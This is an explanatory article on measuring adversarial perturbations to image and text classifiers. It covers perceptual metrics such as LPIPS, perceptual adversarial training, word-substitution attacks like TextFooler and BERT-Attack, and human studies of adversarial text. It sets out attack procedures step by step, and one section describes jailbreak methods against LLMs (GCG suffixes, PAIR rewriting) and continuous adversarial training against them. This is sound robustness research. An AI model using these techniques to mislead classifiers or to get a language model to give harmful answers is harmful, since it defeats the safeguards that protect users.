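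The divisors correct for the eye's uneven sensitivity, and the last term matters mainly for blues. For example, the divisor $S_C$ is 1 plus 0.045 times the average chroma of the two colours. A chroma difference of 5 therefore counts as 4.5 between two near-greys with an average chroma of 2.5, but only 1.4 between two vivid colours with an average of 60.

An attacker can use this to put larger changes where the eye is less sensitive. But the formula compares only one pair of colours at a time, so a researcher still has to combine the results for all the pixels, for example by taking their L2 norm. The total then doesn't depend on where the changes are or on the texture around them.

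Wasserstein distance treats brightness as a material that has to travel from one pixel to another. If $T_{ij}$ is the amount moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$ and $c_{ij}$ is the distance between them, it is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one image into the other:

$$W(x, x') = \min_{T \geq 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = x'_j$$

Wasserstein distance requires both images to have the same total brightness, so suppose we scale each total to 1. Moving a lone white dot by one pixel then gives a distance of 1 and moving it by twenty pixels gives a distance of 20, while every Lp norm gives the two moves the same size. Shifting the stripes by one pixel also gives a distance of 1.

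Wasserstein distance handles small shifts much better than a norm does, but it is too small for fine-grained changes. The distance from a plain grey picture to a checkerboard of single black and white pixels is only 0.5, because half the brightness moves by one pixel. Yet anyone would see the checkerboard on an enlarged 32 by 32 picture.

### Comparing a network's features with LPIPS

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares what happens inside an image classifier when it processes the two pictures. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it as follows:

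1. Run both images through the same network and record the outputs of several layers. Each layer gives a grid of positions, with a list of feature values at each position.
2. Scale every list to an L2 length of 1. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only the mix of features matters and not their overall strength.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that layers with large grids don't dominate.
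4. Join all the values into one long list $\phi(x)$ and take the L2 distance between the lists for the two images.

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

The original LPIPS, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, also weights each feature. They fitted the weights to people's judgments of which of two distorted images was more like a reference image. Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out because Zhang and colleagues had found that the metric works well without them.

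*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) compares metrics with human judgments on 12,227 sets of images where everyone had chosen the same distorted image as closer to the original. LPIPS with the network AlexNet agreed with people 92.4% of the time, SSIM 80.8% and L2 79.7%. The distortions were effects such as blur and compression, not attacks.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on adversarial attacks. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a photograph and then an altered version, each for one second with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on seven attacks at three strengths each. The attacks included L2 and L-infinity noise, slight warping, recolouring and changes to an image's JPEG encoding. Some pairs were identical, and participants called only 4.1% of these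 different.

An attack's average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of its images that people called different. LPIPS did better than L2 even with an untrained network, so some of its advantage must come from the network's structure rather than its training.

This is good evidence that LPIPS can be used to compare how visible different attacks are. It is weaker evidence for using a single LPIPS budget for all images, because averaging over many images hides the differences between them. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the visibility threshold may depend on the image.

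Sen and colleagues measured just-noticeable changes and found that SSIM and distances between network features both fitted people's thresholds worse than the 3-norm did. The disagreement with Laidlaw and colleagues' study may be partly because most of the attacks in that study alter much of the picture, while some of Sen and colleagues' changes were tiny.

### Training against an LPIPS budget

Laidlaw and colleagues define a "neural perceptual threat model", in which the attacker may make any change with perceptual distance $d(x, x') \leq \varepsilon$. This budget can include warped and recoloured images that an L2 or L-infinity budget of normal size would exclude.

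Searching within it is harder than searching within a norm budget. Let $g$ be the gradient of the attacker's objective and $J$ the matrix of slopes that gives how each pixel affects each feature in $\phi$. For a small step $\delta$, the LPIPS distance is about $\|J\delta\|_2$, and the best step of a fixed LPIPS size points in the direction

$$\delta \propto (J^\top J)^{-1} g$$

If $J$ were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary L2 step. In a real network the matrix is too large to invert, so the perceptual version of projected gradient descent approximates the step.

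Their stronger attack, LPA, avoids this problem by adding a penalty for leaving the budget. It maximises

$$L(f(x'), y) - \lambda \max\left(0,\; d(x, x') - \varepsilon\right)$$

where $L$ rises as the classifier $f$ moves away from the correct label $y$. The penalty is zero inside the budget. LPA starts with $\lambda = 0.01$, multiplies it by ten whenever the result is over budget, and repeats the search five times. If the final image is still over budget, LPA pulls it back.

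Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a classifier on adversarial examples generated during training, as Mądry and colleagues did for L-infinity, but generates them with a faster version of LPA. The network that computes LPIPS can be a separate AlexNet or the classifier being trained. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each network classified correctly. The "all four" column counts only images that the network classified correctly under every attack (L-infinity, L2, warping and recolouring).

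| Training | No attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1 | Warping | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, own features | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

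PAT matched or beat training on all four attacks, although it trained on none of them and took about a quarter of the time. It resisted warping and recolouring better than networks trained specifically against them, which scored 53.9% and 65.0% respectively. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to LPIPS, which gives similar distances to attacks that are about equally visible, so one moderate budget covers them all. An L2 or L-infinity budget would have to be very large to do the same.

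On ImageNet-100, PAT classified 32.5% of images correctly under every one of five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai and colleagues, 2022) later extended PAT with a penalty on how much a network's features can vary within the budget, and reported the best results at the time on attacks not seen in training.

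PAT gives partial robustness to several familiar attacks at once, but it is clearly worse than L-infinity training against L-infinity attacks. The version with AlexNet features is also about 15 points less accurate on unmodified images than L-infinity training. PAT is far from resisting all attacks within the LPIPS budget. LPA reduced the best network's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100.

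### Turning the attack on the metric

Using a learned metric to define small changes is circular. Researchers want the definition because neural networks react to some changes that people can't see, but the metric is itself a neural network.

Ghildyal and Liu attacked perceptual metrics using 12,227 sets, each containing a reference image and two distorted copies. In each set, they slightly changed the copy that the metric placed closer to the reference until the metric placed the other copy closer. One attack used projected gradient descent with an L-infinity limit of about 4/255, and another changed a single pixel.

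In the table, the two "reversed" columns cover only the sets where the metric initially agreed with people. The last column gives the share of all sets where the metric still agreed with people under projected gradient descent.

| Metric | Agreed before attack | Reversed by gradient attack | Reversed by one pixel | Agreed under gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 80% | 24% | 43% | 61% |
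| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% | 38% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 82% | 20% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 88% | 66% | 11% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% | 72% |

LPIPS with AlexNet was the most accurate of these metrics on unattacked images, but it did much worse than L2 under the gradient attack. DISTS, another metric built on network features, was more robust than L2 to this attack but was still vulnerable to the one-pixel attack.

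An attacker doesn't need access to the metric in use. Ghildyal and Liu altered images to attack LPIPS with AlexNet, using slight warping followed by 20 steps of projected gradient descent. They then tested the same images on other metrics. The images reversed 43% of the previously correct rankings for LPIPS with VGG, 33% for DISTS, 26% for SSIM and 12% for L2. The researchers checked by eye that changes of these kinds were imperceptible, which is weaker evidence than a test on independent viewers.

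In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) altered images to make their LPIPS distance from the originals as large as possible, with L-infinity changes of up to 0.05. Nearly every image in the ImageNet-100 validation set ended up at an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5, where they expect people to see a difference. They call the changes nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is about 13/255, more than three times the level at which people noticed noise on Sen and colleagues' panda image.

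In all these attacks, a small change produces a large distance under the metric, so an LPIPS budget can exclude images that look the same as the original.

### Making the metric harder to fool

R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to the metric. Ghazanfari and colleagues refitted the LPIPS weights to the same human choices while an attacker perturbed one of the distorted images. On distortions produced by neural networks, an L-infinity attack of 8/255 on one of the two images cut the score for agreement with people from 83.5 to 68.4 for LPIPS and from 83.0 to 74.8 for R-LPIPS. Without an attack, R-LPIPS scored almost as well as LPIPS on these distortions but worse on traditional ones, at 70.9 compared with 74.6.

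Ghazanfari and colleagues then used R-LPIPS to limit the size of attacks on Laidlaw and colleagues' networks. With the budget still at 0.5, the accuracy of the PAT network with AlexNet features fell from 9.8% under LPA to 0.2% under the R-LPIPS version. They conclude that stronger attacks easily break the defence.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because R-LPIPS gives smaller distances than LPIPS for the same perturbation. A budget of 0.5 may therefore allow larger changes under R-LPIPS, and the evidence that people can't see them is a set of example images. Laidlaw and colleagues also take a square root at the end of their formula, while Ghazanfari and colleagues don't, so a distance of 0.5 under the first formula would be 0.25 under the second, even with identical features.

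Another approach is to prove a limit on how far an attacker can move the metric. Suppose the feature function $\phi$ never changes by more than the pixels do, measured in L2. By the triangle inequality, perturbing a distorted copy $x_0$ of a reference image $x$ then gives

$$|d(x, x_0 + \delta) - d(x, x_0)| \leq \|\phi(x_0 + \delta) - \phi(x_0)\|_2 \leq \|\delta\|_2$$

If one copy is 0.3 from the reference and the other is 0.8 away, no perturbation of the closer copy with an L2 size below 0.5 can reverse their order. This is a certificate, a proof that covers every attack within the limit. But the limit is measured in L2, the distance the perceptual metric was supposed to replace. The constraint on $\phi$ also rules out ordinary networks, which can greatly amplify small changes.

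### Several scores instead of one

Some researchers now report perceptual distances as a description of the damage, without treating any value as a threshold of visibility. *RAID* gives these averages for its adversarial images, with the standard deviation after each:

| L-infinity budget | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
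| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

The spread in LPIPS at 8/255 is almost as large as the average, so a shared budget doesn't mean equal distortion. According to *RAID*, even a low LPIPS value supports only the claim that measured distortion is low, not that the change is imperceptible.

Which attack does less damage can also depend on the metric, so Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report nine quality measures in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*. Six, including LPIPS and DISTS, compare the altered image with the original. NIQE and CLIP-IQA score the altered image on its own, and FID compares the whole set of altered images with the clean set.

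At a budget of 16/255, images from an attack called OPS were much further from the originals by LPIPS than images from plain projected gradient descent (0.293 versus 0.155). But the OPS images looked more natural by NIQE (6.75 versus 8.29, where lower is better for both metrics). These results are consistent because an image can differ clearly from its original and still look ordinary on its own.

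Comparing attacks at one fixed budget can also mislead because their success rates differ. In this test, projected gradient descent fooled models 32% of the time and OPS 96%. Dai and colleagues therefore varied the budget and compared attacks at equal success rates. To succeed about half the time, one older attack needed a budget of 22/255 and a newer one 6/255. Stronger attacks could match projected gradient descent's 32% with much smaller budgets, and they then scored better on the quality measures. Dai and colleagues didn't test this on people, and they call human studies the natural next step.

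## Why are text attacks measured by counting changed words?

Text researchers usually count the words that an attack replaces because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a small amount. They divide the count by the length of the text to get a word substitution rate. This rate doesn't measure changes in meaning, so word-level attacks also need rules for which replacements are allowed, and these rules strongly affect the results.

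### Every replacement has the same size

To use a norm on text, a researcher first has to turn the words into numbers. One-hot coding is the neutral way to do this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it represents each word as a list of 50,000 numbers, all zero except for a 1 in that word's position. Numbering the words in dictionary order instead would make the distances arbitrary, since neighbouring entries would differ by 1 even if their meanings were unrelated.

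Replacing a word changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If an attack replaces $k$ words, exactly $2k$ entries change, each by 1, so

$$\|\delta\|_1 = 2k, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{2k}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = 1$$

None of these sizes depends on which words the attacker picks, so replacing "terrible" with "horrific" is as large a change as replacing it with "wonderful". An L2 budget therefore only limits the number of replaced words. A budget of 3, for example, allows up to four replacements, because $\sqrt{8}$ is 2.83 and $\sqrt{10}$ is 3.16. An L-infinity budget is useless here because it allows no change if it is below 1 and every other text of the same length if it is 1 or more.

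Text papers still use the notation of image research. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial text by a limit on the $p$-norm of the change and names L-infinity, L2 and L0 as common choices. When it compares attacks, though, it reports the share of words replaced, which is L0 divided by the length of the text.

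The usual justification for pixel budgets, that tiny changes to many pixels go unnoticed, doesn't carry over to text either. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that every change to a text is perceptible. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) likewise say in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. Word attacks are therefore closest to sparse pixel attacks, whose changes also tend to stand out.

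### Measuring distance between embeddings

Language models represent each word or token by an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers. Words used in similar ways tend to have nearby vectors, so the L2 distance between embeddings depends on which word replaces which. This seems to restore the information that one-hot coding loses.

One problem is that a small budget may not contain any other word. Suppose two embeddings both have length $R$, and let $c$ be their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The distance between them is

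$$\|u - v\|_2 = R\sqrt{2 - 2c}$$

A budget of $0.1R$ therefore reaches the second word only if $c$ is at least 0.995. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a word-replacement attack that accepts words as synonyms if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. At a similarity of 0.7, the distance is $0.77R$, nearly eight times the budget.

Most points within a distance budget in embedding space are not words. An attacker can round a perturbed pixel value to the nearest of 256 levels and barely change it, but rounding a perturbed embedding to the nearest word often gives back the original word and otherwise jumps to a different one. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, note that an arbitrary point in this space is unlikely to correspond to a valid word or sentence.

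Words with nearby embeddings can also have opposite meanings, because models learn embeddings largely from surrounding words, and "good" and "bad" appear in many of the same contexts. Attackers therefore often use counter-fitted embeddings, which researchers have adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. Alzantot and colleagues object to replacing every word with a near neighbour, warning that even good synonyms can produce a bad sentence if the attack ignores grammar.

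Embedding distance is useful for suggesting replacements one word at a time, but it's a poor measure of how much a whole text has changed.

### Embedding budgets in adversarial training

L2 budgets on embeddings remain common in the adversarial training of language models, where nobody has to read the altered input. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, describe their use against jailbreak prompts, which are instructions written to make a model give harmful answers. Searching for such prompts token by token is slow. Continuous adversarial training instead perturbs the embeddings $\mathcal{E}(x)$ of a harmful prompt $x$ to make a harmful response $y$ as likely as possible:

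$$\max_{\|\delta_1\|_2,\, \dots,\, \|\delta_n\|_2 \,\leq\, \varepsilon} \; \log p_\theta\left(y \mid \mathcal{E}(x) + \delta\right)$$

Training then makes the harmful response less likely and a safe one more likely. Because embeddings are continuous, the search can use projected gradient descent, as image attacks do. The budget applies to each token separately, so every token can move by the full $\varepsilon$ at once. The budget therefore works like L2 within a token and like L-infinity across the prompt.

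The budgets can be very small. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes training GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) against ten-step attacks that could move each token's embedding by at most 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length. By the calculation above, even at 10% an attack can reach another embedding of average length only if the two vectors point in almost exactly the same direction. The model therefore trains mostly on inputs that no text could produce.

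Fu and Wang offer a partial explanation for why this should help against real prompts. They study simplified transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input, and prove an upper bound on the error under attack. The bound gets lower as the radius used in training grows. This result gives a plausible mechanism but doesn't guarantee the same for a full-sized language model.

Experiments suggest that continuous training protects against some attacks better than others. *MixAT* (2025) reports tests on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Continuous training cut the success rate of GCG, which appends a string of optimised tokens to the prompt, from 85% to 12.5%. Against PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt, the rate fell only from 97.5% to 55%. For 67.5% of the harmful requests, at least one of the attacks tried still worked.

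The MixAT method paraphrases a harmful request, then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase. This reduced the share of requests on which at least one attack worked to 15%. A small ball around the embeddings of one wording evidently leaves out many other wordings of the same request.

### Why a count needs a synonym set

Counting changed words is more practical than measuring an embedding distance because anyone can check the count by comparing the original and altered texts, and it doesn't depend on a particular model's embeddings. A low count also means that most of the text is unchanged.

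But changing a single word can change the meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", which changes one word in eight, or 12.5%. To rule out such changes, an attack usually limits each word's replacements to a list called a synonym set. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) defines the attacker's problem as choosing at most one replacement from each word's list.

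This makes it possible to count the altered texts. If a text has $W$ words with $T$ synonyms each, the number of versions with exactly $k$ changed words is

$$\binom{W}{k} T^k$$

If an attacker changes exactly two of 20 words, and each word has five synonyms, there are 190 ways to choose the words and 25 ways to replace them, which gives 4,750 texts. If the attacker may change any number of words, each position has six options (the original word or one of its five synonyms). Excluding the unchanged text, that gives $6^{20} - 1$ texts, or about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula as $(T+1)^W - 1$, for $W$ words with $T$ synonyms each.

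Allowing at most four changes, or 20% of the words, shrinks the search to about 3.2 million texts. Without the synonym sets, any word in a vocabulary of 50,000 could be a replacement, and changing two words would give about 475 billion texts, most of them nonsense or different in meaning.

An attacker could try all 4,750 texts, but not all $3.7 \times 10^{15}$. Word-level attacks therefore use shortcuts, which can fail even when the search space contains an adversarial text, so proving that there is none takes a certificate.

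### How TextFooler works

TextFooler needs the target model's confidence scores but not its gradients or its internal design. It attacks a text as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score for the correct label falls. If the deletion flips the model's answer, add the rise in the new label's score. Rank the words by this total, leaving out common function words such as "the" and "when".
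2. Take the highest-ranked word and list up to 50 words whose counter-fitted embeddings have a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 with it.
3. Remove candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text. Compare the sentences using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector, and reject candidates that fall below a similarity threshold.
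5. Run the target model on every version that is left. If any of them flips the label, return the one most similar to the original. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most, and return to step 2 with the next word.

The attack fails if it runs out of words to change. As an example of the ranking, suppose that deleting "delightful" lowers a review's score for "positive" from 0.9 to 0.4 and raises its score for "negative" from 0.1 to 0.6. Because the predicted label changes, the word's importance is the sum of the two score changes, $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$.

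In one example from Jin and colleagues, TextFooler reversed a classifier's prediction on a 12-word line from a film review by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". This changed three of the 12 words, or 25%.

Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a pretrained language model they had adapted to classify short film reviews. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. When they changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Changing the same number of words can therefore reduce accuracy by very different amounts, depending on which words the attack changes.

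### Other attacks, other constraints

Alzantot and colleagues had published a genetic attack the year before. It keeps a population of 60 altered texts and improves them for up to 20 rounds. In each round it picks pairs of texts, favouring those that come closest to fooling the model, and combines each pair by choosing each word at random from one of the two texts. It then replaces one more word in each new text.

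To choose that replacement, the attack takes up to eight near neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space and uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding words. It then selects the one that most raises the score for the wrong label. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) reports that the language-model filter removes about 65% of candidates on average.

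The genetic attack also limits the share of words it can change, to 20% in a film review and 25% in a test of textual entailment, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library of published attacks, lists the 20% cap as one of six constraints on this attack.

The genetic attack succeeded 97% of the time on IMDB film reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average, and 70% of the time on entailment, changing 23%. The entailment sentences it could alter averaged nine words, so the 25% cap on changed words usually allowed two changes, and the typical successful attack made both.

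PWWS, the attack by Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words. It can also swap a name for another of the same type, such as one place for another. For each word, it finds the replacement that most lowers the correct label's probability. It then ranks the words by combining that drop with the drop caused by marking the original word as unknown. It replaces words in that order until the predicted label changes.

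*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT itself to propose replacements, so the candidates depend on the context. It leaves the original word visible because, if it hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT might suggest "dog", which fits the sentence just as well but changes its meaning. BERT's predictions don't separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the method removes antonyms with a dictionary.

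| Attack | Source of replacements | Further checks | Limit on changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | Up to 8 neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Language model keeps the best 4 | 20% or 25% |
| TextFooler | Up to 50 neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Part of speech, sentence similarity | None |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms, names of the same type | None | None |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's top predictions | Antonym filter for sentiment, sentence similarity | A set share of the most important words |

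Li and colleagues compared three of these attacks on BERT classifiers. Each cell gives the classifier's accuracy under attack, followed by the share of words the attack changed.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before attack | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 10.6%, 15.4% | 12.5%, 22.0% | 51%, 16.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 95.6% | 5.1%, 4.1% | 6.6%, 12.8% | 31.0%, 10.1% |
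| IMDB reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 11.4%, 4.4% | 13.6%, 6.1% | 45.7%, 4.9% |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 15.5%, 1.1% | 19.3%, 11.7% | 58.3%, 1.1% |

BERT-Attack lowered the model's accuracy more than TextFooler did on all four datasets, and it changed fewer words. The difference in words changed was largest for fake news, where TextFooler changed roughly 100 words per article and BERT-Attack about ten. The genetic attack lowered accuracy much less, but its figures for IMDB and fake news come from only 50 texts each, and it used the strict filter described above.

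Ren and colleagues tested PWWS, which isn't in this comparison, on older kinds of network, and the results depended heavily on the task. PWWS cut one network's accuracy on IMDB from 86.55% to 5.50% by changing 3.81% of the words. On Yahoo! Answers questions, which the model had to sort into ten topics, it changed 35.10% of the words and accuracy was still 53%.

### When two substitution rates are comparable

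Substitution rates are a fair comparison of search methods only if the attacks have the same target model, texts and permitted replacements. Ren and colleagues kept all of these the same when they compared PWWS with simpler methods on IMDB. Choosing words and synonyms at random changed 22.01% of the words, nearly six times the rate for PWWS, and fooled the model less often. As with sparse pixel attacks, the measured count is only an upper limit on the smallest number of changes that would work.

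Different synonym sets can have an even larger effect. Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews with several search methods. They tested each method with three sources of replacements: counter-fitted embeddings, WordNet, and HowNet, a database that breaks words down into basic units of meaning. Each source came with its own similarity filters. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

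| Search method | Counter-fitted embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank words by deletion, as TextFooler does | 33.7% | 54.3% | 91.9% |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 62.1% | 89.3% |
| Beam search, keeping the best 8 texts at each step | 42.7% | 67.3% | 95.6% |
| Particle swarm, which moves a population towards its best members | 47.2% | 74.9% | 96.6% |

Switching from counter-fitted embeddings to HowNet raised the success rate of all four search methods by about 50 points or more, while switching between the methods changed it by at most 21 points.

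Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded more often than the genetic attack and changed fewer words. Morris and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to looser constraints. They give the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement as 0.5 for TextFooler and 0.75 for the genetic attack, although Jin and colleagues' paper says 0.7 for TextFooler. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded more often. When they tightened TextFooler's limits on meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

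A lower substitution rate can be a sign of worse replacements. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's sentence-similarity check, the share of words changed in short film reviews fell from 16.7% to 14.8%, and BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. The attack improved on both measures, but in one review that mentioned a "melrose place", it changed "place" to "mise", where the full attack had changed it to "spot".

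The length of the text matters too. TextFooler changed 18.5% of the words in an entailment test where the sentences averaged eight words, and 6.1% of the words in IMDB reviews averaging 215. The entailment rate is higher, but it amounts to one or two words per sentence, compared with about 13 per review.

Most of these attacks stop as soon as the label flips, without looking for the smallest number of changes. Liu and colleagues argue that attacks aimed only at fooling the model tend to replace too many words. Their attack, HydraText, treats fooling the model, changing few words and preserving meaning as three separate objectives. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a genetic algorithm that replaces words with synonyms and tries to replace as few as possible.

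### Character edits and Levenshtein distance

An attacker can also misspell words. Morris and colleagues explain that the attacker is trying to produce a string the model doesn't recognise but a reader can easily correct. Counting changed words is too coarse for these attacks, because a typo and a completely different word both count as one change.

The usual alternative is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. To compute it for strings $a$ and $b$, let $d(i, j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of $a$ and the first $j$ characters of $b$. Then

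$$d(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} d(i-1,\, j) + 1 & \text{(delete)} \\ d(i,\, j-1) + 1 & \text{(insert)} \\ d(i-1,\, j-1) + [a_i \neq b_j] & \text{(substitute or keep)} \end{cases}$$

The bracket is 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they match. The starting values are $d(i, 0) = i$ and $d(0, j) = j$, since turning a string into an empty one takes one deletion per character.

| Change | Words changed | Levenshtein distance |
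|---|---|---|
| "terrible" to "terible" | 1 | 1 |
| "now" to "not" | 1 | 1 |
| "terrible" to "horrible" | 1 | 2 |
| "film" to "movie" | 1 | 5 |

Levenshtein distance measures how different two strings look, which can be nearly the opposite of how different their meanings are. Changing "It is now safe" to "It is not safe" takes one edit, while changing "film" to "movie" takes five. A limit on character edits therefore suits attacks that use misspellings much better than attacks that use synonyms.

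Meng and Wattenhofer point out that character changes often produce invalid words, which people are likely to notice and a simple spell checker can correct before the text reaches the model. Synonym attacks use only correctly spelled words, so a spell checker can't undo them.

The same calculation works with whole words in place of characters, which is useful if an attack inserts or deletes words. Adding "Honestly" to the start of a 20-word review moves every later word by one place. The word-level Levenshtein distance is 1, but a position-by-position comparison would count nearly every word as changed, just as pixel norms do when a picture shifts sideways.

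### Large language models

The substitution rates in this section come from attacks on classifiers built on BERT and older networks, all from 2020 or earlier, so they don't show how many words an attacker would need to change to mislead a current large language model.

Attacks on large language models also tend to take forms that a substitution rate doesn't describe. Fu and Wang divide current jailbreak attacks into token-level attacks, which modify or insert tokens, and prompt-level attacks, in which people or other models write or rewrite the whole prompt. In the *MixAT* tests on an undefended Llama3-8B model, the token-level attack GCG succeeded on 47.5% of harmful requests and the prompt-level attack PAIR on 67.5%.

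GCG adds a suffix to the original request without changing the request's own words. Its substitution rate is therefore zero, however strange the suffix looks, but its Levenshtein distance in tokens equals the length of the suffix. Rewriting the whole request can give a substitution rate close to 100% without changing what the user is asking for.

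## Do readers miss a change of a few words, and does the meaning survive?

Readers often notice the changes, and the meaning survives less well than the papers introducing these attacks suggest. In a survey of 378 people, participants thought a computer had altered 60% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21% of ordinary ones. They still gave most of the adversarial texts the original label, so a favourable review usually read as favourable despite the strange wording.

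The number of changed words doesn't determine whether the meaning survives. Changing "Take two tablets with food each morning" to "Take ten tablets with food each morning" replaces one word in seven and multiplies the dose by five. Changing it to "Have 2 pills alongside breakfast every day" replaces all seven words but gives the same instruction.

Attacks on classifiers make the same kind of change. In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a film review. The classifier's label switched from negative to positive, and some readers might agree with the new label.

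### What 378 readers thought of nine attacks

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran nine word-replacement attacks against sentiment classifiers for film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and for Yelp reviews. They kept only texts of up to 50 words. They recruited 378 participants, 200 through Prolific, a paid survey platform, and 178 through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels. Of these participants, 136 were native or bilingual English speakers, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited proficiency.

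Each participant first read five adversarial texts mixed with five unrelated ordinary ones, without seeing any originals. For each text they chose a sentiment, judged the grammar, rated how clear the meaning was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more adversarial texts, were told how many words had changed in each, and tried to pick out the changed words. Finally, they compared those four texts with the originals and judged whether the changes had added grammar errors or altered the meaning.

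| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers called it computer-altered | Readers said it added grammar errors | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 16.4% | 1.70 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 39.1% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 55.4% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 48.0% | 2.09 |
| FGA (a faster genetic attack) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 34.5% | 2.67 |
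| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 43.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA (another genetic attack) | 87.5% | 59.1% | 47.0% | 2.58 |
| All nine | 71.9% | 60.3% | 40.6% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | | |

Participants disagreed with the original label on 28% of the adversarial texts and 11% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. For four of the nine attacks, the difference from unaltered texts was not statistically significant.

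BAE and CLARE did worst on both label and meaning, although participants were least likely to say these two had added grammar errors. Both take their replacements from a language model's predictions, as BERT-Attack does, so a new word can fit the sentence but reverse its meaning. With only two sentiments to choose from, 55% is close to guessing.

When participants suspected a text, they picked out 45% of the changed words. When they knew how many words to look for, they found 52%. The texts in that task had between 20% and 25% of their words changed on average, so random guessing would have found about 20% to 25% of the changed words.

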